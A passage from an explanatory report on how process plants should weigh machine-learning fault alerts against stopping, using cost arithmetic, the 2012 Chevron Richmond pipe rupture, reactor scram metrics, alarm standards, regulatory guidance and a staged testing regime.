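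running on = *p* × *U* = 0.44 × 4 = 1.76

stopping at once = *N* = 1

checking first = *C* + *p* × [*q* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × *N*]

If 20 per cent of real faults trip the plant before the check ends:

checking first = 0.02 + 0.44 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.72

If 80 per cent do:

checking first = 0.02 + 0.44 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.52

With the slower faults, checking is the cheapest option because it spares the plant a needless stop in 56 per cent of cases. With the faster ones, the check usually finishes too late, so stopping at once is cheapest. The two options cost the same when the check finishes too late for about 41 per cent of real faults. The price of the check hardly matters here, but the operator needs to know how long it takes compared with how fast the fault develops.

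An alert from the same model at its lower threshold, with only a 9 per cent chance of being right, gives a different answer:

| Option | 44% chance of being right | 9% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Run on | 1.76 | 0.36 |
| Stop at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Check first, 20% of real faults trip the plant before it ends | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Check first, 80% do | 1.52 | 0.33 |

Here a check is best at either speed, and stopping at once is by far the worst option. Without a check, stopping is better than running on only when the chance that the alert is right exceeds the cost of a normal stop divided by the cost of an unexpected one (*N* ÷ *U*), which is 25 per cent in this example. If an unexpected stop cost only twice as much as a normal one, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and running on after the 44 per cent alert would cost slightly less than stopping, at 0.88 times the cost of a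 normal stop.

Over a year, the model at its higher threshold gives about 16 alerts, of which seven are right. Running on after every alert would cost 28 units, stopping every time would cost 16, and checking first would cost about 11.5 with the slower faults. Stopping every time would also mean nine needless restarts. Given the record of start-ups, the cost of a normal stop has to include the risk of the restart as well as the lost production, or the calculation will favour stopping too often.

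### When the assumptions fail

A check doesn't have to catch every real fault to be worthwhile. If it wrongly clears one in ten of the real faults still developing when it ends, the average cost with the slower faults rises from 0.72 to about 0.83, which is still less than the cost of stopping at once.

The assumption that a normal stop always avoids the trip is much harder to defend. If 80 per cent of real faults trip the plant within, say, a half-hour check, many of them will also trip it during a shutdown that takes hours. Let *s* be the share of real faults that trip the plant even though the operator began a normal shutdown immediately, and count each of these as an unexpected stop:

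stopping at once = *N* + *p* × *s* × (*U* − *N*)

With *s* at 40 per cent, this comes to 1 + 0.44 × 0.4 × 3, or about 1.53. That is slightly more than the 1.52 for checking first, so stopping at once is no longer the best option. A normal shutdown is best for a fast fault only if its first steps, such as cutting feed and heat, quickly take the strain off the failing part.

Those first steps may be worth taking on their own while someone checks. Suppose that cutting the load during the check costs 0.1 in lost production and lowers the share of real faults that beat the check from 80 to 30 per cent:

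cut the load and check = 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.44 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.96

Cutting the load first is slightly cheaper than stopping at once, even if the stop always works. It also keeps the plant running if the alert is false. The gain depends entirely on the load cut slowing the fault, which is plausible for an overloaded compressor but not for a stuck gauge.

Engineers can do this arithmetic beforehand for each kind of alert, since an operator should not be doing it while an alert is on the screen. The engineers can then turn the answer into an instruction, such as to check the second gauge within ten minutes and reduce the feed if the check is inconclusive. They can also see which numbers change the answer and focus on measuring those.

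### Why safety limits come first

The calculation treats an unexpected stop as an expense of 4 units. That holds only if the protection works and the plant stops safely. Suppose instead that it fails once in every 100 times it is needed and that the resulting accident costs 10,000 units:

running on = 0.44 × (0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10,000) = about 46

If the protection fails once in 1,000 times, the figure is about 6. It now depends almost entirely on the chance of a rare failure and the price put on a catastrophe, and nobody in the control room can estimate either during an upset. Averaging also weighs deaths against production, although the people who might die don't share in the savings.

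Plants therefore set hard limits in advance and let the safety instrumented system enforce them. The system trips the distillation column at 0.9 barg, whatever a model predicts and however much a shutdown would cost that day. A reassuring anomaly score doesn't justify bypassing the trip, especially as the model may rely on the same faulty sensor as the operator. Nor does it justify ignoring a written instruction to stop when a gas detector sounds or a cooling supply fails.

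Below those limits, an alert can give the operator a reason to stop earlier than the rules require. Clarke recommends that companies should not penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for comfort. Some of these stops will look unnecessary afterwards. By the figures above, a plant that stopped at once on every 44 per cent alert would stop unnecessarily more often than not, but would still spend less than one that always ran on.

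## Why do operators hesitate to stop a plant?

An operator may keep the plant running even when the expected loss from stopping is smaller than the expected loss from continuing. This is because a stop causes an immediate loss of production that everyone on site can see, while any accident it prevents goes unseen.

| | The fault was real | There was no fault |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the plant | Lost production, and perhaps a damaged part that justifies it | Lost production and nothing to justify it |
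| The operator runs on | A trip, damage or an accident | An ordinary shift |

If an alert has a 44 per cent chance of being right, an operator who keeps the plant running will have an ordinary shift more often than not, while one who stops it will always have to explain why. The stop can also be long. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally of trips at American nuclear reactors, shows that reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power over the last five years. That figure presumably includes repairs, so a needless stop would probably be shorter.

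David Woods, who studies how organisations manage risk, calls a choice to give up production for safety a sacrifice decision. People have to make it on uncertain evidence, because by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late for a normal shutdown. Woods's *How to Design a Safety Organization* uses NASA as its test case. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators found that NASA had failed to balance safety risks against intense production pressure. In *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, Woods and Cook (1999) argue that systems under pressure move towards the limits of what they can safely do.

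A good decision to stop a plant as a precaution will often look like a mistake afterwards. At the 25 per cent threshold in the earlier cost example, operators would find nothing wrong after about three stops in four. If every stop at a plant turns out to have been necessary, its operators are probably waiting too long to stop it.

### The leak at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, more than two and a half hours after a worker had found it dripping. No machine-learning alert was involved. The case shows how people decided whether to stop a unit when they could see the leak, but they might have responded differently to an alert that predicted one.

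The pipe carried light gas oil from a crude oil distillation column at about 338°C. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives this sequence:

| Time | What people saw or knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3:50 pm | Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe, and no valve could isolate the pipe from the column | The worker who found it told a supervisor |
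| About 4:00 | The leak ran at about 40 drips a minute, and insulation hid its source | The supervisor and the shift team leader judged it serious but too small to require a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department |
| From 4:15 | Inspectors said corrosion was thinning the pipe, but measurements suggested it would last until 2016 | The group suspected local damage, such as rubbing on a support, and considered a clamp |
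| About 5:00 | The oil was still dripping | The shift team leader told the console operator to cut the flow by 5,000 barrels a day |
| Later | The pipe moved when firefighters pulled at the insulation with a pole | Contractors built a scaffold so that firefighters could strip the pipe by hand |
| Later still | Vapour appeared, and oil-soaked insulation caught fire | Firefighters put out the flames and used water jets to knock off more insulation |
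| Just before 6:30 | Oil was spraying from the pipe | Several managers decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours |

A vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All 19 survived, and six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

Inspectors had taken reassuring measurements on a pipe elbow whose steel contained plenty of silicon. The section next to it, which burst, had almost none, and steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster. The oil was also close to the temperature at which it could catch fire without a spark, but some firefighters believed it was at about 54°C.

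The attempt to learn more about the leak may have helped cause the rupture. Tests on the metal suggest that the firefighters' pole may have gone through the thinned pipe. A check usually seems less disruptive than a shutdown, but this one also put people next to hot oil.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that there had been time for an emergency shutdown, or at least for getting the liquid out of the line. The group at the scene knew early on that they could not isolate the line, and the refinery's instruments showed how hot the oil was. Those two facts justified stopping, even though nobody at the scene knew how thin the pipe was, as the investigators later did.

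### Everyone had the authority to stop

Chevron's "Stop Work Authority" policy allowed anyone to halt unsafe work. Some people at the leak were uneasy about stripping the insulation, and some recommended shutting down the unit, but none of them formally used this authority. The console operator cut the flow when instructed, while the discussion about stopping continued outside.

One employee told the investigators that after giving an opinion, "I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested reconsidering the job and shutting down the line, but a manager replied that the job was an emergency and had to be done at once. The employee stopped arguing and later explained, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." These two employees described deference and fear of trouble rather than concern about the cost of lost production.

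About 40 people gathered at the Richmond leak over the afternoon, which may have made it harder for any one of them to object. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, workers there had stopped jobs over missing protective equipment or bad weather, but found it harder when stopping meant shutting down a unit.

The refinery had also kept operating with a leak before. In April 2010, a pipe carrying hot jet fuel began to leak, and people who ran the unit expressed serious concerns about keeping it going. The unit kept running for two days, until the leak became much worse. An organisation that has done this once without serious consequences may come to treat it as normal.

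After a fire killed four people at the Tosco Avon refinery in 1999, managers said that workers had been free to stop the job and should have done so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that such authority is a weak safeguard. Workers have to use it when the pressure to finish is greatest, they may have to contradict a supervisor, and idle contractors cost money.

### What workers said in surveys

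In a 2008 survey at the Richmond refinery, before the fire, 95 per cent of the 389 operators and mechanics who answered said that people should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 per cent said that they would do it themselves. The survey did not separate console operators from those who work outside.

| Answer | Group | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I stop anyone's unsafe work at any time | Managers and engineers | 77% | 64% |
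| Stopping unsafe work could get you in trouble | Operators and mechanics | 7% | 12% |
| People will stop it and know they will be backed up | Operators and mechanics | 42% | 39% |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls the fall among managers and engineers statistically significant, but only 47 of them answered in 2008, compared with 139 in 2010. The Board's description of its test suggests that it treated the 2008 percentages as exact. A simple comparison that allows for chance variation in both years gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the fall could well be due to chance. The rise in operators and mechanics who feared trouble is more convincing (p of about 0.02), though that result comes from singling out one of four answers to test.

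In both years, well under half of the operators and mechanics said that people who stopped unsafe work could count on support, and the share hardly changed. The Board suggests that such attitudes could explain why nobody used their authority in 2012, but the survey can't show what the people at the leak believed.

The Board also cites a 2010 RAD Group study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services. They stepped in directly in 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw. Those who didn't step in mainly worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted they could stop the work. Challenging a colleague is different from shutting down a plant, so the 39 per cent figure can't be applied to console operators. Both surveys asked about unsafe work in general, and neither measured how long an operator waits before stopping a unit.

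### How American regulators count reactor trips

Performance measures can add to the pressure to keep running. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks how often each reactor trips, which the nuclear industry calls a scram. The guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, gives the formula, as NEI (2013) sets out:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran

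The rate is the number of scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year at 80 per cent availability. A rate above 3 brings more attention from the regulator, a rate above 6 requires a stronger response, and a rate above 25 is unacceptable. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and had three scrams would have a rate of 2.6. A fourth scram would raise it to 3.5, so operators there might feel more pressure to avoid a scram than operators at a reactor that had had none.

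| How the reactor stops | Does it count as an unplanned scram? |
|---|---|
| Automatic scram during a fault | Yes |
| Manual scram in response to a fault | Yes |
| Manual scram at 35 per cent power or less, within a normal operating procedure | No |
| Normal shutdown without a scram | No, though a large unplanned change in power can count under a separate measure |

NEI (2009) introduced the 35 per cent rule in a revision. The separate measure covers unplanned power changes of more than 20 per cent of full power, and its first threshold is 6 rather than 3. NEI (2026) confirms that the scram measure still covers all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic.

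If an automatic scram is certain, replacing it with a manual one leaves the scram count the same, because either kind adds one. But if the chance of an automatic scram is 44 per cent, waiting adds 0.44 scrams on average, while a manual scram adds one. The count therefore discourages precautionary scrams, which are the kind an alert might prompt. It gives operators a reason to begin a normal shutdown early instead, if they have enough time.

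NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) reports that some industry representatives warned that counting manual scrams could send operators and managers the wrong message. The representatives proposed counting unplanned shutdowns instead, defined as those completed within 15 minutes of the first step to stop the reactor.

The NRC tried the new measure alongside the old one for six months. According to NRC (2002), the volunteer plants reported the same eight scrams under both measures. But when staff reviewed the industry's 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed. They also concluded that the new measure would not remove an operator's reason to avoid a "hit" on the record, so the NRC kept the old one.

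Neither NRC document cites an operator who delayed a scram to protect the figures. The concern that operators might do so is plausible, but the industry also had an interest in a measure that might count fewer events. NukeWorker counts 779 scrams since 2011, of which operators started 315, or about 40 per cent, by hand. These figures don't show how many scrams came later than they should have.

It can also be unclear whether a stop counts as a manual scram or a normal shutdown. In a presentation, NEI (2024) asked for clearer rules on manual scrams that form part of a normal shutdown, such as those made after the generator has disconnected from the grid. Operators shouldn't have to consider how a stop will be counted when deciding whether to stop a reactor.

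Chevron tracked 26 measures at its Richmond refinery, including mechanical availability, utilisation, overdue inspections and open temporary leak repairs, and considered the results in managers' performance reviews. None of the measures gave credit for a precautionary stop. A manager who looked only at availability would see every such stop as a loss, although there is no evidence that these measures influenced anyone at the leak.

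### How an alert changes responsibility

An alert could make it easier for an operator to stop a plant, because the operator could show a supervisor a prediction as well as give an opinion. This is an inference, since neither the Richmond fire nor the NRC's counts provide a test of it.

A model could also strengthen the case for keeping a plant running. At Richmond, the people who favoured a shutdown had to argue against measurements that seemed to show the pipe was sound. A model using the same measurements would probably have matched the inspectors' assessment and raised no alert, which would have weakened the case for a shutdown further.

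Alerts also leave a record. Suppose operators kept the plant running after every alert from the hypothetical hourly model at its lower threshold. The log would contain an ignored alert before nine of the year's ten upsets. After an accident, an investigator could easily find that alert and ask why nobody acted on it. That question is fair only if the investigator also considers the roughly 88 false alerts from the same year. An operator who stopped the plant needlessly could be criticized for the opposite reason, since the same log would show how often such alerts were wrong.

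Operators who expect blame whether or not they stop the plant may try to protect themselves by passing every alert to a manager, which leaves less time to act, or by acknowledging alerts without checking them. If engineers and managers also receive an alert, each person may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

In September 2009, nearly three years before the pipe burst, Chevron's metallurgists recommended inspecting every section of pipe at risk from this type of corrosion, and the Richmond line was in the highest-priority group. The refinery's maintenance planners rejected proposals to inspect or replace the section that later burst because they judged from existing measurements that it would last. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that no senior manager was responsible for carrying out the recommendation. A model's alert could fail in the same way if nobody with authority has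 to respond to it.

### Written criteria, authority and fair review

Written stopping criteria let people decide before an emergency what justifies a shutdown. After the fire, Chevron introduced a procedure for leaks that clears the area of people who aren't needed and gathers specialists at a safe distance to work through a checklist. It covers the likely cause, the pressure and temperature, the pipe's history, and whether the contents are toxic or hot enough to ignite by themselves. The procedure also lists situations in which the unit must shut down. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown.

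That is a judgement about a past accident, not a test of the procedure. If the checklist had based the decision on the likely cause, it would not have helped much at Richmond, because the group had the cause wrong. The question about temperature would have helped whatever the cause. Good criteria therefore use facts people can establish quickly, such as whether they can isolate the line, and don't depend on a correct diagnosis.

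Shutdown criteria can also require proof that it is safe to keep running, so that uncertainty becomes a reason to stop. The Board criticised an industry guide for not recommending a shutdown when people cannot isolate a leaking line or prove that it is safe to keep running. Applying this rule to every alert would cause far too many stops, but a plant could use it for the few alerts that predict a serious release. The operator would then begin a normal shutdown if nobody had ruled out the fault within a set time.

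Operators need the authority to stop the plant without approval when a fault develops fast, because an operator with ten minutes can't use five of them to look for a manager. Richmond shows that a general right to stop is not enough. A specific instruction to the console operator would probably work better, because the operator could follow it without overruling a group. Practice may also help. Clarke recommends testing operators on shutdown procedures every year and drilling each of them on the main scenarios every three years.

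Fair review matters most when a stop turns out to be unnecessary. Reviewers should ask what the operator knew at the time, how reliable that kind of alert had been and how long a check would have taken. They should ask the same about decisions to keep the plant running, including those that ended well. A review limited to stops would have covered the end of the 2010 jet fuel leak but not the two days before it.

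It is easier to find advice to adopt fair review than evidence that it makes operators stop a plant sooner. A plant could at least measure whether its staff trust fair review by repeating the Richmond survey's question about support. If the share who expect support stays near 39 per cent after a change in policy, the new policy has not yet convinced staff.

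## What rules and tests should govern the use of alerts?

Reviewers can fairly judge an operator's response to an alert only if the plant has decided beforehand what the operator must do. Published standards supply most of these rules for alarms, but plants have to write most of the rules for machine-learning alerts themselves.

### May an alert count as an alarm?

The American standard is ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), from the International Society of Automation. The international standard, IEC 62682, grew out of an earlier edition of ISA-18.2. Its 2022 edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. According to its contents list, it covers the justification for each alarm, response procedures, testing, monitoring, change control and audits. EEMUA 191 gives guidance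 on many of the same topics.

None of the three is law in itself, but a regulator or insurer may expect a plant to follow them. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) claims that regulators and insurers treat ISA-18.2 as accepted good practice, and therefore as the minimum. Siemens sells control systems, so its claim isn't an independent legal opinion.

The standards cover alerts in much less detail than alarms. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the safety consultancy exida, quotes ISA-18.2, which defines an alert as a report of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm. exida notes that the standard adds no requirements for handling alerts. EEMUA describes an alert as something to assess or act on "when time allows". ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) later added recommendations on alerts, prompts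 and notices.

Whether a warning is an alarm depends on what the operator must do and how soon, not on whether a model produced it. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) treats a model's calculated value as an ordinary basis for an alarm. A plant could therefore estimate a vessel's level from its flows and set an alarm on the estimate at 80 per cent. Like any other alarm, it would need a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out.

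The Energy Institute says operators should always act on an alarm at once, unless a higher-priority one is waiting. A forecast that is right 44 per cent of the time is therefore a poor candidate for an alarm, because more than half of the resulting actions would be unnecessary. That is tolerable only if the action is a quick check.

ISA gives little guidance on forecasts in particular. It names predictive alarming as an enhanced method, but lists model-based predictive alarming among the subjects its 2012 report does not cover. The part of ISA-18.2 on enhanced methods also contains no mandatory requirements.

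The Energy Institute says operators may adjust an alert's set point to suit how they are running the plant. This older rule doesn't work very well for model alerts, because if each shift chose its own threshold, nobody could work out from the log how reliable the model was. A common threshold that only engineers can change avoids this.

### Credit for the operator's response

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, asks a different question, which is how much an operator's response reduces the risk of an accident. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would arise and then divide by a risk reduction factor for each independent layer of protection:

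risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ probability that the layer fails when needed

According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction claimed for the ordinary control system to a factor of 10, the same limit HSE sets for an ordinary alarm. It allows at most two such claims per accident scenario, and they must be independent of each other. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes some engineers who give an alarm no credit and others who claim more than 10.

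The hypothetical hourly model would be unlikely to qualify for this credit. At its higher threshold it misses three precursors in ten, so even an operator who responded perfectly to every alert would achieve a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. At the lower threshold it misses one in ten, so the factor would just reach 10 if the operator handled all of the year's 97 alerts without a mistake.

A plant can multiply the risk reduction factors of an alarm response and an alert only if the two fail independently. Suppose each has a factor of 10, meaning that it fails 10 per cent of the time, and half of the alarm response's failures come from a stuck gauge or a distracted operator, which would defeat the alert too. Both then fail together at least 5 per cent of the time, so their combined factor is at most 20, rather than the 100 that multiplying would give.

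*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article by the consultancy Petro Solutions, advises counting only one alarm per event as a protection layer in most cases, because the alarms usually rely on the same person and screen. It makes an exception for a tank being filled from a lorry, where a separate sensor warns the driver, who can shut the lorry's valve. By that reasoning, an alert and an alarm at the same console should together count as one layer.

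The safety instrumented system has to stay separate from the machine-learning model because engineers must show how often the safety system will fail, and a model's failure rate can change whenever plant conditions drift or someone retrains it. The model may read data from the safety system, but it should not be able to change a trip point or bypass a trip.

### What regulators and security agencies advise

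The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. This voluntary guidance covers AI connected to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies hold people responsible for safety and advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

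Much of CISA's advice applies directly to alerts. It says companies should know when a model is likely to fail, compare its false alerts with the base rate of true ones, and log its inputs and outputs. It also says they should test the model away from the live plant first and set limits at which the plant goes back to systems without AI. CISA prefers that companies send data out of the control network rather than give an outside model a standing connection into it, which an attacker could use.

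CISA gives less guidance on how well a model must perform. Its worked example, an invented project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aims for 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent gain in equipment effectiveness. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and sets no limit on missed failures. A model could therefore meet the downtime target in a year with few failures and still miss the most serious one.

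In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators also say that the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on how much it does without a person. On that basis, an alert that leaves every alarm and trip in place needs less scrutiny than a system that moves valves. Britain's HSE, in *HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence*, expects companies to assess and control the risks of AI that affects health and safety, under the same law that covers other workplace risks.

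### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

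These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law delayed their start until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The critical-infrastructure entry covers only safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power station's model may fall under it. A chemical works or refinery doesn't qualify just because an accident there would be serious, though a site that also supplies heat to a town might have to consider the heat supply separately. A model could also come under the Act as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure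 equipment, if the product needs outside certification.

The company's intended use of the alert also matters. An alert that helps planners schedule pump repairs is probably not a safety component. But a company that claimed risk reduction for an alert under IEC 61511 would find it hard to argue that the alert had no safety function under the AI Act.

Awareness of automation bias is also a limited safeguard, since an operator can understand the bias and still follow a wrong alert. The plant needs to find out what its operators do when the model is wrong.

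### Four stages of testing

CISA recommends moving from simple tests to more realistic ones before a model reaches the live plant. Its testing advice focuses on the system and doesn't call for trials of how operators respond. The sequence proposed below adds those trials, based on the evidence on false alerts and advice. No published trial shows that plants using this sequence have fewer accidents.

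| Stage | What to measure | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Upsets caught, false alerts a year, lead time | The model misses too many upsets, or warns too late for the planned response |
| Silent running beside the plant | False alerts, late or missing data, hours out of service | False alerts far exceed the number in the replay |
| Simulator trials | Diagnosis, response time and plant outcome with correct, false and missing alerts | Operators act on false alerts without checking, or handle missed faults worse than they do without the model |
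| Limited advisory use | Checks completed on time, workload, the outcome of each alert | An alert delays the response to an alarm, or someone uses the model's silence to justify bypassing a trip |

The replay should use records from after the training period, with the threshold already fixed, and only the data the model would have had at the time. For example, a laboratory result that arrived four hours after the sample can't support a ten-minute warning. Missed upsets should count as zero lead time, so a model that gives 12 minutes' warning of seven upsets in ten averages 8.4 minutes.

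One year of records isn't enough to estimate a model's detection rate precisely. If the model catches seven of ten upsets, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent. If it catches 21 of 30, the range narrows only to roughly 51 to 85 per cent.

In silent running, the model receives live data but operators don't see its alerts. This is the last chance to measure the model before operators start responding to its alerts and correcting problems early, which can make true alerts look false. An engineer still has to read the alerts, and must tell the shift if one points to a danger and other evidence supports it.

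Three months of silent running can show much more about false alerts than about misses. At the expected false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent, the hourly model should give about two false alerts in that time. If the real rate on the plant is 1 per cent, it will give about 22, an obvious difference. Seven would be a sensible point to halt, because a model performing as expected would reach seven less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that false alerts are independent, but one bad sensor may produce several. The same three months would contain only two or three upsets. If there were two, a model that misses three in ten would have about an even chance of catching both, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the model rarely misses upsets.

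Simulator trials can make up for the shortage of real events. An operator could experience roughly a year's worth of alerts and missed faults at the model's higher threshold in 19 runs: seven with correct alerts, nine with false alerts and three with a fault but no alert. The plant should mix in some uneventful runs and vary the order between operators. Each operator also needs comparable runs without the model so that the plant can tell whether the alerts helped.

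The most important test runs for safety are those in which a fault occurs without an alert. If operators find these faults later than they do with no model, they have begun to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the plant is healthy. More training might correct this. If it doesn't, the plant is better off without the alerts, however accurate they are.

Advisory use can then start on one unit, with a named engineer reviewing every alert. The operator may check, correct the process or stop under the ordinary rules, and existing alarms and trips stay unchanged. At 16 alerts a year, six months would produce about eight, so this stage mainly tests whether the procedure works on a real shift.

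### One alert, from display to closure

Take the 20-cubic-metre vessel again, with 50 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 44 flowing out. At 2 pm the level is 70 per cent and rising by 0.5 points a minute, and the model forecasts an alarm at 2:20 and a trip at 2:40. A plant could set out the response like this:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The alert appears on the console of the operator who runs the vessel |
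| By 2:02 | The operator accepts the alert and becomes its owner; otherwise it goes to the shift supervisor as well |
| By 2:05 | The operator compares the second level gauge with the first and looks at both flows |
| By 2:10 | Unless the checks have ruled out a real rise, the operator cuts the inflow to 44 and calls the supervisor |
| If the alarm sounds | The operator switches to the alarm procedure, whatever stage the alert has reached |
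| When the level is steady | The operator records the cause and closes the alert |

The alert should show the two forecast times, the readings behind them and the first check the operator should make. It should also give the model's record as a count, such as "7 of the last 16 alerts were right". If the alert said only that the vessel was behaving abnormally, the operator would have to find this information while the level rose.

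Having a single owner makes responsibility clear, but that person isn't always at the console. ISA (2019) notes that operators in large plants may be spread out, on foot or off site, so a message to the central control room may not reach the right person. A slow alert about a plugged tube could go to the maintenance planner, as long as the console operator knows not to trust the affected reading in the meantime.

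The ten-minute limit allows for a forecast that is too optimistic. If the rise speeds up as in the earlier example, the alarm sounds after about 12 minutes and the trip follows at 20. The operator will still have cut the inflow before the alarm, and doesn't need the supervisor's approval to do so.

The log should record when the alert appeared, what the operator checked and did, and which version of the model was running. An engineer then reviews the data and classes the alert as real, false or unresolved. If a fault was corrected, the engineer estimates what the level would have done without the correction. Reviewers can class an alert as unresolved instead of guessing. If 16 alerts include seven real ones, six false and three unresolved, the plant can report that between 44 and 63 per cent were right.

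The guidance to suppress alerts during an alarm flood makes sense for alerts about equipment that is already in alarm. An alert about a nearby unit that is not in alarm may still be useful, so the plant could keep it on screen but mute its sound.

### When the model is unavailable or has changed

A failed model produces no alerts, so operators can mistake the failure for normal plant operation. If the server stops at 2 am and the screen keeps showing the last normal score, an operator may rely on that score until morning. The display should show the time of the latest calculation and mark the model as unavailable as soon as it misses one. The operator should then tell the supervisor, note the outage for the next shift and go back to any routine checks that the model had replaced. If the plant can't run safely without the alerts, they are serving as a layer of protection without having been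 assessed as one.

CISA advises companies to cover AI system failures, and ways to bypass or replace the system, in their existing safety and incident procedures. It also suggests contracts that let the plant switch off AI features and require the supplier to report any sign of improper advice. The supplier should also have to announce model updates, since an update can suddenly change the alerts even when plant staff have changed nothing.

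Any change to the model should go through the plant's ordinary change control, and so should changes to the plant that affect the model's readings. How much testing to repeat depends on the change:

- After replacing a sensor with an identical one, engineers can check that the new readings match the old range.
- After retraining the model or moving its threshold, they should repeat the replay and a period of silent running. The old version can stay in service meanwhile if it still works.
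- After changing what the alert tells operators to do, they should repeat the simulator trials.

Operators need to hear about each change before their shift, including how many alerts to expect. Otherwise they will judge the new version by the old one's record.

After launch, alerts are too infrequent to reveal drift. The hourly model gives only about four in three months, but it calculates about 2,190 scores, so engineers can track those instead. If the average score in steady running gradually rises, they can investigate before false alerts become more frequent. They should also review every alarm and trip that came without an alert, because the alert log does not record misses. The limit of seven false alerts in three months can still apply, and a model that reaches it goes back to silent running until engineers find out why.

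CISA shares Bainbridge's concern about lost skills and recommends training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. The plant could test whether operators' skills are fading by running simulator sessions with the model switched off and comparing each operator's results with those from before the model's launch.
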